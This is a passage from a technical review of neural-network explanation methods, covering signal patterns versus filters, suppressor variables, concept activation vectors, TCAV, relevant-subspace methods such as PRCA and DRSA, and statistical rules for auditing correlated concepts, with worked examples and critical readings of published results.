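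2. Estimate a pattern for each unit from only those images that give a positive sum. The rectifier discards negative sums, so the weights have to cancel distractors only when the sum is positive.
3. To explain a new image, start at the output and work backwards, as one would when computing a gradient.
4. At each unit, use the pattern in place of the weights. This is PatternNet, which produces a picture of the signal. PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by its pattern entry, and produces a heatmap.

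The pattern for step 2 is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y])

where E is the average over all images and E₊ the average over images with a positive sum. The numerator resembles a covariance, and the denominator scales the result so that w·a₊ = 1. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors, after which an explanation costs about as much as a gradient.

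Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG-16, an image classifier. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and checked how well a linear model could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. A good estimate leaves little to predict. Directions taken from the weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did little better than random directions. The learned patterns removed much more, on images that were not used to estimate them. This is good evidence that weights and signals point in different directions in real networks. The test is less fair as a comparison of methods, because the patterns are derived by optimizing the same criterion that it measures.

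In another test, they replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the patches that the heatmap ranked highest. The network's confidence fell fastest with the PatternAttribution ranking. A simpler version of the method, with one pattern for positive and negative sums together, did worse than using the weights. But the test measures how well a heatmap finds whatever the network depends on. Wilming and colleagues showed that a simple version of the test itself assigns importance to suppressors, so it cannot show that PatternAttribution leaves them out.

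### Planted shapes and smoothed noise

Testing that requires images in which someone has planted both the signal and the suppressors. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built such a benchmark three years before the watermark study. Each dataset has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, and each image contains a T-shaped or L-shaped figure made of four blocks, or both. There are four tasks:

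- In the linear task, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right the other.
- The multiplicative task has the same layout, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

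The backgrounds are random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates the suppressors by making neighbouring pixels share noise. A network can use a pixel just outside the T to estimate the noise under the T and subtract it, even though that pixel contains no information about the class. The correct explanation consists of the pixels in the shapes, so any importance assigned to other pixels counts as a false positive.

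Clark and colleagues ran sixteen attribution methods on networks with at least 80% accuracy. Smoothing the noise made explanations worse in most cases, as the theory predicts, and no method was best throughout. With smoothed backgrounds, a plain edge-detection filter again beat nearly all of them on the moving and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others, and they did worse on moving shapes than on fixed ones. A pattern is an average over many images, which suits a shape that stays in the same place. The two methods also tended to highlight both shapes, which helped them get the best scores on XOR, where both shapes are present.

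The XOR task also shows a gap in the definition of importance. Within each class, the T is brighter than the background half of the time and darker the other half. A pixel in the T therefore has no association with the class on its own, and a strict reading of the definition would exclude it. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features linked to the target by construction as important, but an auditor can't apply that criterion to an ordinary dataset, which wasn't constructed from a known rule.

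### PatternLocal

A single pattern for the whole dataset may average away a feature whose role differs from image to image. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern around each image, using a method they call PatternLocal. It starts from LIME, an older method that switches parts of an image off in many combinations, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's weights approximate the network's behaviour near the image, but they also mark suppressors as important, as any filter does. PatternLocal then computes the linear model's output for real training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image being explained. It uses these outputs instead of the true labels because the labels would explain the task rather than the network. Each feature's score is its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the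 output's weighted variance plus a small stabilising constant.

An example with three inputs shows the correction. Let x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where s1, s2 and d are independent and each have variance 1. The class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign, which a model can compute from the product (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) = s1·s2. At s1 = 1, s2 = 2 and d = 1, the gradient of this product is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor x3 gets a score as large in magnitude as that of x2. Multiplying the gradient by the inputs' covariance matrix gives a pattern of (2, 1, 0), in which the suppressor's score is zero.

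The suppressor's score is exactly zero only if the covariances among similar images match those in the whole dataset. They nearly match in a wide neighbourhood but not in a narrow one. If the inputs are normally distributed and a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1 selects the similar cases, the pattern becomes proportional to (2, 1.27, −0.36). As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the pattern approaches the gradient and the suppressor regains its full score. But a neighbourhood that is too wide blurs the local behaviour the method is meant to capture, so the user has to choose the width.

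On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving tasks. As smoothed noise gradually replaced random noise in the XOR task, every other method got worse but PatternLocal stayed stable, as one would expect if it removes suppressors. On the moving task with smoothed noise, edge-detection filters matched or beat PatternLocal.

Results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two errors, and lower is better for both. The distance error measures how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, and the stray share is the fraction of importance outside them.

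| Method | Distance error, all regions | Stray share, all regions | Distance error, scores above 0.9 only | Stray share, scores above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

Over all regions, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than Integrated Gradients on both measures. It had the lowest distance error only when the researchers kept just the regions that scored above 0.9. Even then, its stray share was higher than that of Integrated Gradients, although the Integrated Gradients share varied greatly between scans. These figures do not support the conclusion by Gjølbye and colleagues that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

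They also chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the true masks on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one and several competitors had none. An auditor with a real network would have no masks to tune against and would have to pick the neighbourhood width some other way.

### Concept directions in a layer

The same distinction applies when the inputs are a layer's activations instead of pixels. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer meant to represent one concept, such as "timestamp in the picture". Computing one requires example images with and without the concept. Most researchers train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weights, so their CAV is a filter. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the pattern instead.

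Let A be a table with one row of activations per image, t the list of concept labels, h the direction and b a constant offset. One common filter-based CAV, from ridge regression, is the h that minimises

‖t − Ah − b‖ + λ‖h‖

where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The pattern-based CAV minimises

‖A − t·hᵀ − b‖

The filter predicts the label from the activations, while the pattern predicts the activations from the label. The second problem has a simple solution, h = cov(A, t) / var(t), which needs no tuning. If the labels are 1 and 0 and a share p of the images has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The variance of the labels is p(1 − p), so this factor cancels and

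h = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

Pahde and colleagues illustrate the difference with two activations. The concept adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Both activations contain a little independent noise, plus stronger noise along a slanted line whose angle the researchers vary. If the slanted noise lies along (0.71, −0.71) with variance 1, and the independent noise has variance 0.1, the best linear detector has weights proportional to (0.6, 0.5), about 40 degrees from the concept's direction. These weights reduce the effect of the slanted noise, so they change when its angle changes. The difference of means stays at (1, 0), apart from sampling error.

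The filter is still the better detector. In this example, its AUROC is 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the pattern, which doesn't cancel the noise. High detection accuracy is therefore not evidence that a CAV points along the concept.

Changing an activation's units also affects patterns and filters differently. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 makes its entry in the pattern 1,000 times larger, which is correct because the concept now moves that activation 1,000 times as far. In a filter from ordinary logistic regression, the entry becomes 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, but Pahde and colleagues say that people often skip this.

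They tested both kinds of CAV in three trained networks on three datasets with known concepts:

- In ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, they put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In Bone Age, a set of hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group.
- In FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds, each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random.

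The experiments compared each CAV's direction with the true direction, measured as the change in activations between versions of the same image with and without the concept. In VGG-16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was in all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, but the filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The other two networks showed the same trends. Rescaling the activations brought the filters closer to the true direction but did not close the gap.

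### What the direction does to a sensitivity score

A wrong direction matters most when someone uses it to test whether the network relies on the concept. Kim and colleagues introduced a popular test for this in 2018, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For each image with the concept, it computes how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly along the concept activation vector (CAV). This is the dot product of the score's gradient and the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of these images with a positive result. A TCAV score near 0.5 indicates that the concept has little influence, a score near 1 indicates that it consistently raises the class score, and a score near 0 indicates that it consistently lowers it. Because the test counts only signs, a tiny but consistent effect scores as high as a large one.

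Suppose a linear model's gradient is (1, −1) and the concept's true direction is (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the model ignores the concept. If noise turns a filter-based CAV to (1, 0.4), the dot product becomes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1 even though the concept has no effect. In a simulation of this kind, Pahde and colleagues found that the sensitivity measured with the filter-based CAV changed with the angle of the noise, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern-based CAV stayed at zero.

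The test on trained networks checks for the opposite error. The FunnyBirds classifiers had to use each class's defining part, because nothing else distinguished the classes, so their TCAV scores should lie far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave the maximum average distance, 0.5, in all three networks. Filter-based CAVs did so in one and understated the dependence in the other two. Patterns can therefore detect reliance that filters miss, but the test doesn't establish that they avoid false alarms in real networks, since every concept in it mattered and a method that always reported strong influence would have scored just as well.

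The filter is better for deciding whether a new image contains a concept, as in systems that score an image for named concepts and then classify it from those scores. The pattern is better for finding the direction in which the layer encodes the concept, and so for measuring or changing what happens along that direction. For this reason, later training methods, covered in a following section, penalise networks along difference-of-means directions.

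### When the pattern absorbs another concept

A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups of images. In FunnyBirds the other parts were random, so on average they contributed nothing. Fel and colleagues state that the difference of means gives the concept's direction when other factors are under control, but most image collections don't control them.

Of the 1,000 auditing photos described earlier, 200 have a microscope rim, and 190 of those also have a timestamp. No other photo has a timestamp. If the layer encodes the rim as 1 on its first activation and the timestamp as 1 on its second, without noise, photos with a timestamp have a mean activation of (1, 1). Of the 810 photos without a timestamp, 10 have a rim, so their mean is about (0.01, 0). The difference between the two means, which is supposed to give the timestamp direction, is (0.99, 1), so it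 includes the rim almost as strongly as the timestamp.

If the network's score depends only on the rim, its gradient is (1, 0), and the sensitivity to the "timestamp" is 0.99 for every photo. The TCAV score is 1, so the audit wrongly attributes the rim's effect to the timestamp. The filter avoids this error because the second activation alone identifies every timestamp, so the filter's weights are (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 0. Once the second activation is noisy, however, the rim helps identify the timestamp, and the filter gives it weight as well.

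Better examples can correct the pattern. Comparing the 190 photos that have both marks with the 10 that have only a rim gives a difference of (0, 1), which is the correct direction. With real noise, however, an average over 10 photos would be unreliable. Inserting a timestamp into copies of the same photos would avoid that problem, but this works only for concepts that can be added to an image without altering anything else. If every photo with a rim also had a timestamp and no other photo had one, the labels for the two marks would be identical, and neither a filter nor a difference of means could separate them. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

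## Finding the part of a layer that carries the prediction

Computing a concept activation vector requires labelled examples, so an auditor can do it only for a concept that someone has already thought of. For example, nobody will label photos for a microscope rim until someone notices that many melanoma photos have one. An auditor can instead search a layer for the directions that the output depends on, and then look at what they represent.

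Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard tool for reducing a layer to a few directions, picks the directions along which the activations vary most. But activations can vary a lot without affecting the output. For example, differences in skin tone might spread the activations widely even if they don't affect the melanoma score.

### Principal relevant component analysis

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, changed PCA to take the output's response into account. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) has four steps:

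1. Run images of one class through the network and record the activations a at the chosen layer.
2. For each image, use an attribution method to compute a context vector c, which has one entry per activation and describes how the output responds to that activation. With gradient times input, c is the gradient. With LRP, each entry is the activation's relevance score divided by its value.
3. Define the relevance of a subspace as R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc), where the columns of the matrix U are the subspace's axes.
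4. Find the U with the highest average relevance, keeping the axes perpendicular and of length 1.

For a single axis u, the relevance is (u·a)(u·c). It is high when the activations reach far along u and the output responds to movement along u. The best axes are the eigenvectors of the matrix

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

with the largest eigenvalues, where E is the average over images. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The average relevance along each eigenvector is half its eigenvalue. Replacing c with a turns PRCA into uncentred PCA, which measures how far the activations lie from zero rather than from their mean.

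An invented layer with two activations shows how uncentred PCA and PRCA differ. The output equals the second activation and does not depend on the first, so c = (0, 1) for every image. The first activation has mean 0 and variance 9, the second has mean 1 and variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Uncentred PCA picks the first activation because its average square is 9, compared with 2 for the second. Because c is constant, PRCA depends only on the mean activations. Σ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), and its top eigenvector is (0, 1), so PRCA picks the second activation, which determines the output.

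### Relevance above the total

PRCA does less well if the ignored activation has a mean of 3 and nothing else changes. Σ now has rows (0, 3) and (3, 2), and its top eigenvector is about (0.585, 0.811), which mixes the two activations. The relevance along this eigenvector is (0.585 × 3 + 0.811 × 1) × 0.811 = 2.08, which exceeds the layer's total relevance of 1. The relevance along the perpendicular axis is the remaining −1.08.

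The axis tilts because turning it towards the ignored activation makes the projection u·a much larger but the response u·c only slightly smaller. An axis with high relevance can therefore include features that the network doesn't use. Layers that end in a rectifier are prone to this, because their activations are never negative and so usually have positive means.

PRCA can mix the rim and the timestamp in the same way. In the earlier example with 1,000 auditing photos, each mark has its own activation and the score depends only on the rim. The mean activations are (0.2, 0.19) and c is (1, 0), so the top PRCA direction is about (0.93, 0.37), which includes some of the timestamp.

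The subspace's relevance also exceeded the layer's total in real networks. In VGG16 with LRP, Chormai and colleagues measured an average relevance of 13.63 for the PRCA subspace and 11.47 for the whole layer. With Shapley values, the figures were 44.69 and 17.22. They interpret the excess as a sign that PRCA leaves out inhibitory activations, which count against the class. That may be part of the reason, but the invented layer has the same excess without any inhibition.

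### Keeping only the subspace

A direct way to check whether a subspace carries the prediction is to discard the rest of the layer and see whether the network still classifies correctly. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, using the ResNet18 classifier and ImageNet's domestic cat classes. As they added PRCA directions in order of relevance, accuracy rose, levelled off, and returned to its original value only once they included directions with negative eigenvalues, which PRCA ranks last. With an intermediate number of directions, accuracy was reasonable for two of the cat classes and near zero for the others, because the leading directions favoured classes that the network already separated by a wide margin. The original PRCA method was designed for one class at a time, so a task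 with several classes is a hard test for it.

The 2026 paper revises PRCA by subtracting the mean from the activations, which gives ã, and by adding two terms to the matrix:

E[ãcᵀ + cãᵀ] + (2/b)·E[ããᵀ] + 2b·E[ccᵀ]

The first added term favours directions with high variance, and the second favours directions the output responds to. b sets the balance between them, and its recommended value is the square root of the activations' total variance divided by the average squared length of c. The revised method regained the original accuracy with about 100 dimensions.

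The revision also fixes the invented layer. Subtracting the mean makes the ignored activation's average of 3 irrelevant. With b = √10, the used axis gets an eigenvalue of 6.96 and the ignored axis gets 5.69, and the two no longer mix. The ignored axis is still a close second, so a subspace with more dimensions can include directions that vary strongly but have no effect. The revision doesn't help with the rim and timestamp, where it gives the same direction, (0.93, 0.37), this time because the two marks are correlated.

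The paper's main purpose was distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. The small network had to match the large one only within the chosen subspace. Replacing the PRCA subspace with one from ordinary PCA lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points in five of six tasks and raised it by 2 points in the sixth. Using the output's response to choose the subspace therefore added little to using variance alone for distillation.

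### Splitting one heatmap into several

PRCA yields one relevant subspace, which may combine several things that the network responds to. Chormai and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which divides the whole layer into K perpendicular subspaces, each intended to respond to something different.

DRSA computes each subspace's relevance on many examples, sets negative values to 0 and scores the division in two stages. It first takes the root mean square of each subspace's relevance over the examples, which favours high relevance on a few examples over moderate relevance on all of them. It then averages the square roots of these values across subspaces and squares the result, which penalises a division that leaves some subspaces with almost no relevance. The table applies this score to three invented divisions, each with two subspaces,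 two images and a total relevance of 4 per image.

| Relevance of subspace A on the two images | Relevance of subspace B on the two images | DRSA score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2.83 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 |

The specialised division gets the highest score. The method starts from random subspaces and improves them in small steps, because no formula gives the best ones directly. After each step, it makes the axes perpendicular again. Chormai and colleagues ran this three times and kept the best result. For a layer with 512 channels, the optimisation took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

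Rotating the activations into the new axes and back leaves the network's output unchanged, so an attribution method can pass relevance back through one subspace at a time and produce a heatmap for each. With LRP or gradient times input, these heatmaps add up to the original one pixel by pixel. With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, only the totals agree, because the researchers approximate part of the calculation. DRSA divided VGG16's heatmap for a photograph of a basketball game into four, which the researchers describe as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

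Subspaces can also capture properties that a heatmap doesn't identify. In a study of six kinds of butterfly, one subspace responded to white dots on both monarchs and admirals, another to the monarch's orange and black texture, and a third to the orange pattern on the admiral's wings. The researchers chose these descriptions themselves by looking at the images and heatmaps with the highest relevance.

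### Patch-flipping

Chormai and colleagues evaluated both methods mainly by patch-flipping, which, like the patch test of PatternAttribution, removes parts of an image in the order that a heatmap ranks them. They replaced patches of 16 by 16 pixels with a fill-in from their surroundings and recorded how the class score fell. They then computed the area under the curve of these scores, so a lower number means that the heatmap ranked the important patches earlier.

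The experiments used 50 ImageNet classes with two separately trained copies of VGG16 and a newer network, NFNet, and seven classes of places with ResNet18. The subspaces for each class were computed from 10,000 activation vectors, taken from 20 positions in each of 500 training images. The table gives the results for a single PCA or PRCA direction.

| Network and attribution method | Whole layer | PCA | PRCA |
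|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LRP | 5.97 | 7.92 | 5.36 |
| VGG16 (second copy), LRP | 4.98 | 6.45 | 4.91 |
| NFNet, LRP | 3.75 | 6.64 | 3.84 |
| VGG16, Shapley | 5.30 | 6.07 | 5.75 |
| VGG16 (second copy), Shapley | 4.98 | 5.85 | 5.56 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.89 | 3.80 |

PRCA scored better than PCA in every setting, although on ResNet18 the difference was far smaller than the error of up to 0.42. PRCA clearly improved on the whole layer's heatmap only for the first copy of VGG16 with LRP, and it did worse than the whole layer in four of the six settings. But it used only one direction out of several hundred, so scoring that close to the whole layer means that this direction identifies mostly the right parts of the image.

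The subspace determines only the order in which patches disappear, and the full network computes every score, so the test does not show that the network could work with that direction alone. The cat experiment is better evidence of whether a subspace carries the prediction because it discarded the rest of the layer.

To test DRSA, the researchers divided each layer into four subspaces and removed the top patches from all four heatmaps at each step. They compared DRSA with random subspaces and with a version that uses only the activations and ignores how the output responds to them.

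| Network and attribution method | Whole layer | Random subspaces | Activations only | DRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LRP | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| VGG16 (second copy), LRP | 4.98 | 3.47 | 2.80 | 2.53 |
| NFNet, LRP | 3.75 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| VGG16, Shapley | 5.54 | 2.96 | 2.76 | 2.52 |
| VGG16 (second copy), Shapley | 5.20 | 2.78 | 2.64 | 2.45 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.23 | 2.40 | 2.16 |

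DRSA had the lowest score everywhere except on NFNet, where it tied with the version that ignores the output. But the drop in score from the whole layer to DRSA exaggerates what the method achieves. On VGG16, random subspaces already produced 60% to 88% of that drop, probably because four different rankings cover more of the image than one. Using the output's response lowered the score modestly, for example from 3.20 to 2.81.

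A division also scores higher on the test when its heatmaps highlight different places, so separating the raggedness of a mole's border from its colour does not raise the score.

### Removing a watermark shortcut

The most useful demonstration of DRSA concerns a known shortcut in VGG16, which relies on Chinese-character watermarks to recognise cartons. Chormai and colleagues used ordinary photographs of cartons to divide a middle layer into four subspaces, and found that the heatmap of one subspace highlighted the watermark. The relevance of this subspace separated photographs that had the watermark from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.909. Grouping whole heatmaps by similarity, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did to find the aeroplane shortcut, reached 0.842.

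They then corrected the network's output by subtracting the amount of the subspace's relevance above its average for carton photographs. They subtracted only this excess because the subspace also contained some legitimate evidence. If the average were 2 and the subspace's relevance for a photograph were 7, they would subtract 5 from the carton score.

The test used cartons and four classes that the network confuses with them, such as crates and envelopes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the photographs that did not show cartons lowered the network's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark subspace's excess relevance restored 3.6 percentage points, and doing the same with any of the other three subspaces helped less. Retraining the last layer on watermarked photographs restored slightly more accuracy, 4.8 points, but it requires knowing about the watermark and producing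 examples of it.

This is stronger evidence than patch-flipping, because the researchers changed the watermark itself and the correction reduced the watermark's effect on the answers. The method works without labels, but a person has to look at the heatmaps and recognise that one of them shows something illegitimate.

### Factors that move the output

Instead of dividing up a layer, one can train a second network to generate images and give it separate controls for what the classifier responds to and what it ignores. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*. Their generator produces an image from a short list of numbers, called latent factors. A few of these, the causal factors α, should change the classifier's output, while the remaining factors should account for everything else in the images. Training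 maximises

I(α; Y) + λ·D

where Y is the classifier's output and D measures how well the generated images match real ones. I(α; Y) is the mutual information, which is how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information normally measures only association. Here it also measures causal influence, because the model assumes that the factors are independent and that they determine the image, which in turn determines the output. The method needs the classifier's probabilities and gradients but no access to its layers.

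The user must choose the number of factors and the weight λ. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues begin with no causal factors and add non-causal ones until the generated images stop improving. They then convert these into causal factors one at a time, raising λ after each conversion until image quality recovers. They stop when another causal factor would add no influence. If λ is too small, several factors may align with the direction that changes the output most and no longer represent the data properly.

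The method treats suppressors differently from a filter. In the two-sensor example, a linear version of the generator would assign the brain signal to α and the interference to the other factor. Raising α would then change only the scalp sensor, which gives the pattern (1, 0) rather than the filter (1, −2).

Like a pattern, a causal factor can include a correlated feature. Timestamps almost always accompany rims in the auditing photos, so a generator that imitates those photos will tend to add both marks together. In the linear version, a change in α that adds 1 unit of rim also adds 0.95 units of timestamp. Changing α changes the classifier's output, as intended, but the viewer can't tell which mark caused the change.

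O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the method on small greyscale images. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, they used one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, while changing the others altered stroke thickness and slant without changing the classifier's prediction. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, they used two causal factors and four others. Randomising a causal factor substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomising any other factor had almost no effect.

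These results show that the separation works when a small generator can imitate the data well. If the generator cannot reproduce a fine detail, such as a thin timestamp, it cannot show that a classifier relies on that detail. The explanation also depends on the images used to train the generator, and someone still has to interpret each factor by watching how the images change. *DXAI* (Kadar and Gilboa, 2025) gives a more direct picture by splitting each photograph into two parts that add up to the original, one that distinguishes its class and one that does not.

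### Features for one chosen behaviour

Language models learn far more features than any single task needs, so it can be more practical to search only for those behind one behaviour. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, presents a method for doing this. Its example is a model that reads short biographies and predicts whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The model predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its prediction depends on gender. The method should identify occupation and gender as the features that account for this behaviour.

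The method groups prompts by the model's behaviour and trains a small network to compress the activations into a few features that must predict the group. For each pair of groups, some examples must also differ in only one feature. This second requirement separates the features, since any mixture of them could otherwise predict the group.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers. They scored how well each learned feature matched a single true factor, with 1 as the best score. On activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 0.86, compared with 0.05 without the second requirement. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as thousands of features with only a few active at a time. The two features that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49. Choosing the best feature for each true factor,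 which requires knowing the factors, raised this to 0.76.

The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers designed the simulated answers to meet its assumption that changing one feature is enough to change the behaviour. The answers also did not come from Llama, so the test shows that the method can recover encoded features that predict a set of labels, but not that it identifies what the model relies on. In a second study, the researchers used Llama's actual refusals and found two features, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. They had no known right answer to compare these features with, and they did not change the features to see whether refusals changed.

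*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, a 2026 paper on language models, finds the subspace that contains most of the gradients of the differences between the model's scores for the answers A, B and C. It then splits a steering direction, which is a vector added to the activations to change the answer, into a part inside the subspace and a part outside. Adding only the part inside kept 93% to 104% of the measured effect, while the part outside had almost no effect. Random vectors of matching size inside the subspace had much weaker effects. A subspace can therefore contain a direction that changes the output even though most directions within it have little effect.

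### Layer, size and attribution rule

PRCA and DRSA both require choosing a layer. A concept may not yet have a simple direction in a layer that is too early, and a layer that is too late may no longer contain a cue the network has already used, as with the lighting correction. Chormai and colleagues also matched individual channels of VGG16 to labelled concepts. They found 10 kinds of object in a middle layer and 31 in a later one, with more than 20 kinds of texture in each. A middle layer is therefore a reasonable place to look for a watermark or a rim, but comparing several layers is safer.

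The user also chooses the number of subspaces. Chormai and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 and found that DRSA usually did better than the version without the output's response, but this comparison can't be used to determine how many distinct features the network uses. A shortcut may share a subspace with legitimate evidence if there are too few subspaces, or spread over several if there are too many.

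*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) treats each channel as a concept in a network that takes DNA sequences as input. This avoids estimating subspaces, and with it the risk of a tilted axis. But in the patch-flipping test on VGG16 with LRP, the most relevant channel did worse than the PRCA direction, scoring 7.67 compared with 5.36 (lower is better).

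The choice of attribution rule matters most, because it determines the context vector c, which every later step depends on. Suppose the output is the first activation, capped at 1, plus half the second. When the activations are 2 and 1, the first contributes 1 to the output and the second contributes 0.5. Using the gradient as the rule gives c = (0, 0.5), because the first activation is past its cap. PRCA then gives the direction (0.53, 0.85), which puts more weight on the second activation. Integrated Gradients gives c = (0.5, 0.5) and a PRCA direction of (0.81, 0.58), which puts more weight on the first.

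Chormai and colleagues chose their attribution methods by patch-flipping whole heatmaps. On the first copy of VGG16, Shapley values scored 4.91, LRP 5.78, Integrated Gradients 6.18 and gradient times input 7.08. LRP takes much less computation than Shapley values, about one forward and one backward pass. For NFNet, they didn't use the best-scoring LRP setting because its heatmaps looked noisier. Since they also used patch-flipping to evaluate the subspaces, the good results are not fully independent of how they chose the attribution methods.

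Errors in attribution can also lead DRSA to produce a "watermark" subspace for a network that doesn't use watermarks as a shortcut. This may happen if relevance scores inside the layer share the bias towards visible watermarks that Clark and colleagues found in heatmaps. In the carton example, adding watermarks to other photographs ruled this out.

Averaging over many images gives some protection against errors in individual heatmaps. Chormai and colleagues altered photographs of Tibetan terriers imperceptibly, making the heatmaps resemble those of unrelated images without changing the network's answer. They had computed the PRCA directions from unaltered photographs, and the heatmap for the first direction stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the manipulated one. The protection weakened as they added directions. Averaging also can't correct an error that the attribution rule makes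 on every image.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes filtered PCA, which in simple cases finds the relevant directions without an attribution rule by weighting PCA with the output. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is x1². Ordinary PCA cannot distinguish the inputs because they all have the same variance. Filtered PCA multiplies each input's squared value minus 1 by the output before averaging. The average is 2 for x1 and 0 for every other input, which identifies x1 as the relevant input. The other averages are 0 only because the inputs are independent, and an unused input correlated with x1 would also have an average above 0.

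## Auditing a list of correlated concepts

An auditor who already suspects certain concepts, such as rulers, band-aids or the patient's sex, can label each picture for every concept on the list and measure how much of a layer each one accounts for. This avoids having to search the layer for unknown directions. Concepts on such lists usually correlate with each other and with the outcome the network predicts, so the results depend on whether the auditor scores them one at a time or together.

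### One at a time or together

Suppose a layer has a single activation, which equals concept A. Concept B has no effect on the layer but correlates with A at 0.6. A common score is R², the share of an activation's variance that a linear model can predict from the concept. If an audit scores each concept alone, A explains 100% of the variance and B explains 0.6² = 36%, so B appears moderately important.

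Adding both concepts to one regression in sequence prevents this double counting, because each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. If A goes first, it gets 100% and B gets 0%, but if B goes first, it gets 36% and A gets 64%. Both orders fit the data equally well, so choosing between these divisions requires a rule. The table compares four rules for this layer and for another whose activation equals A + B.

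| Rule | A, when the layer is A | B, when the layer is A | A, when the layer is A + B | B, when the layer is A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 100% | 36% | 80% | 80% |
| Each concept entered last (partial R²) | 64% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Average over all orders (Shapley R²) | 82% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger concept first | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

For the second layer, A + B has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 and a covariance of 1.6 with A, so A alone explains 1.6² / 3.2 = 80% of the variance. The two concepts contribute equally, but the "stronger first" rule gives 80% to whichever one enters first and 20% to the other. Averaging over both orders gives each concept 50%, but it also gives B 18% in the first layer, where B has no effect.

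Partial R² avoids that false alarm but can miss real effects. Du and colleagues give the extreme case of two identical features. Each adds nothing once the other is known, so both score zero even if the outcome depends strongly on them. An auditor using partial R² could therefore miss a shortcut because the list contained two labels for it, such as "ruler" and "scale marks".

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, frame the choice between scoring concepts separately and jointly as a choice between statistical tests. In their example, a network's "dog" score depends on "stick" when "stick" is considered alone, but may be independent of it given "tail" and "paws". They also prove that a score can depend statistically on a concept whose direction is orthogonal to the classifier's weights. For instance, a score that uses only the first of two correlated activations still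 correlates with a concept encoded in the second, so this kind of dependence doesn't show that the classifier relies on the concept.

Their tests work like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the concept is irrelevant. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each step multiplies it by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction staked and κ is a payoff computed from the data. If the concept is irrelevant, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so an auditor who accepts that error rate declares the concept important once it does. If the bettor stakes half the wealth at each step, reaching 20 takes 17 steps with a steady payoff of 0.4 and 62 steps with a steady payoff of 0.1. Concepts that need fewer steps rank higher.

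### Two earlier repairs

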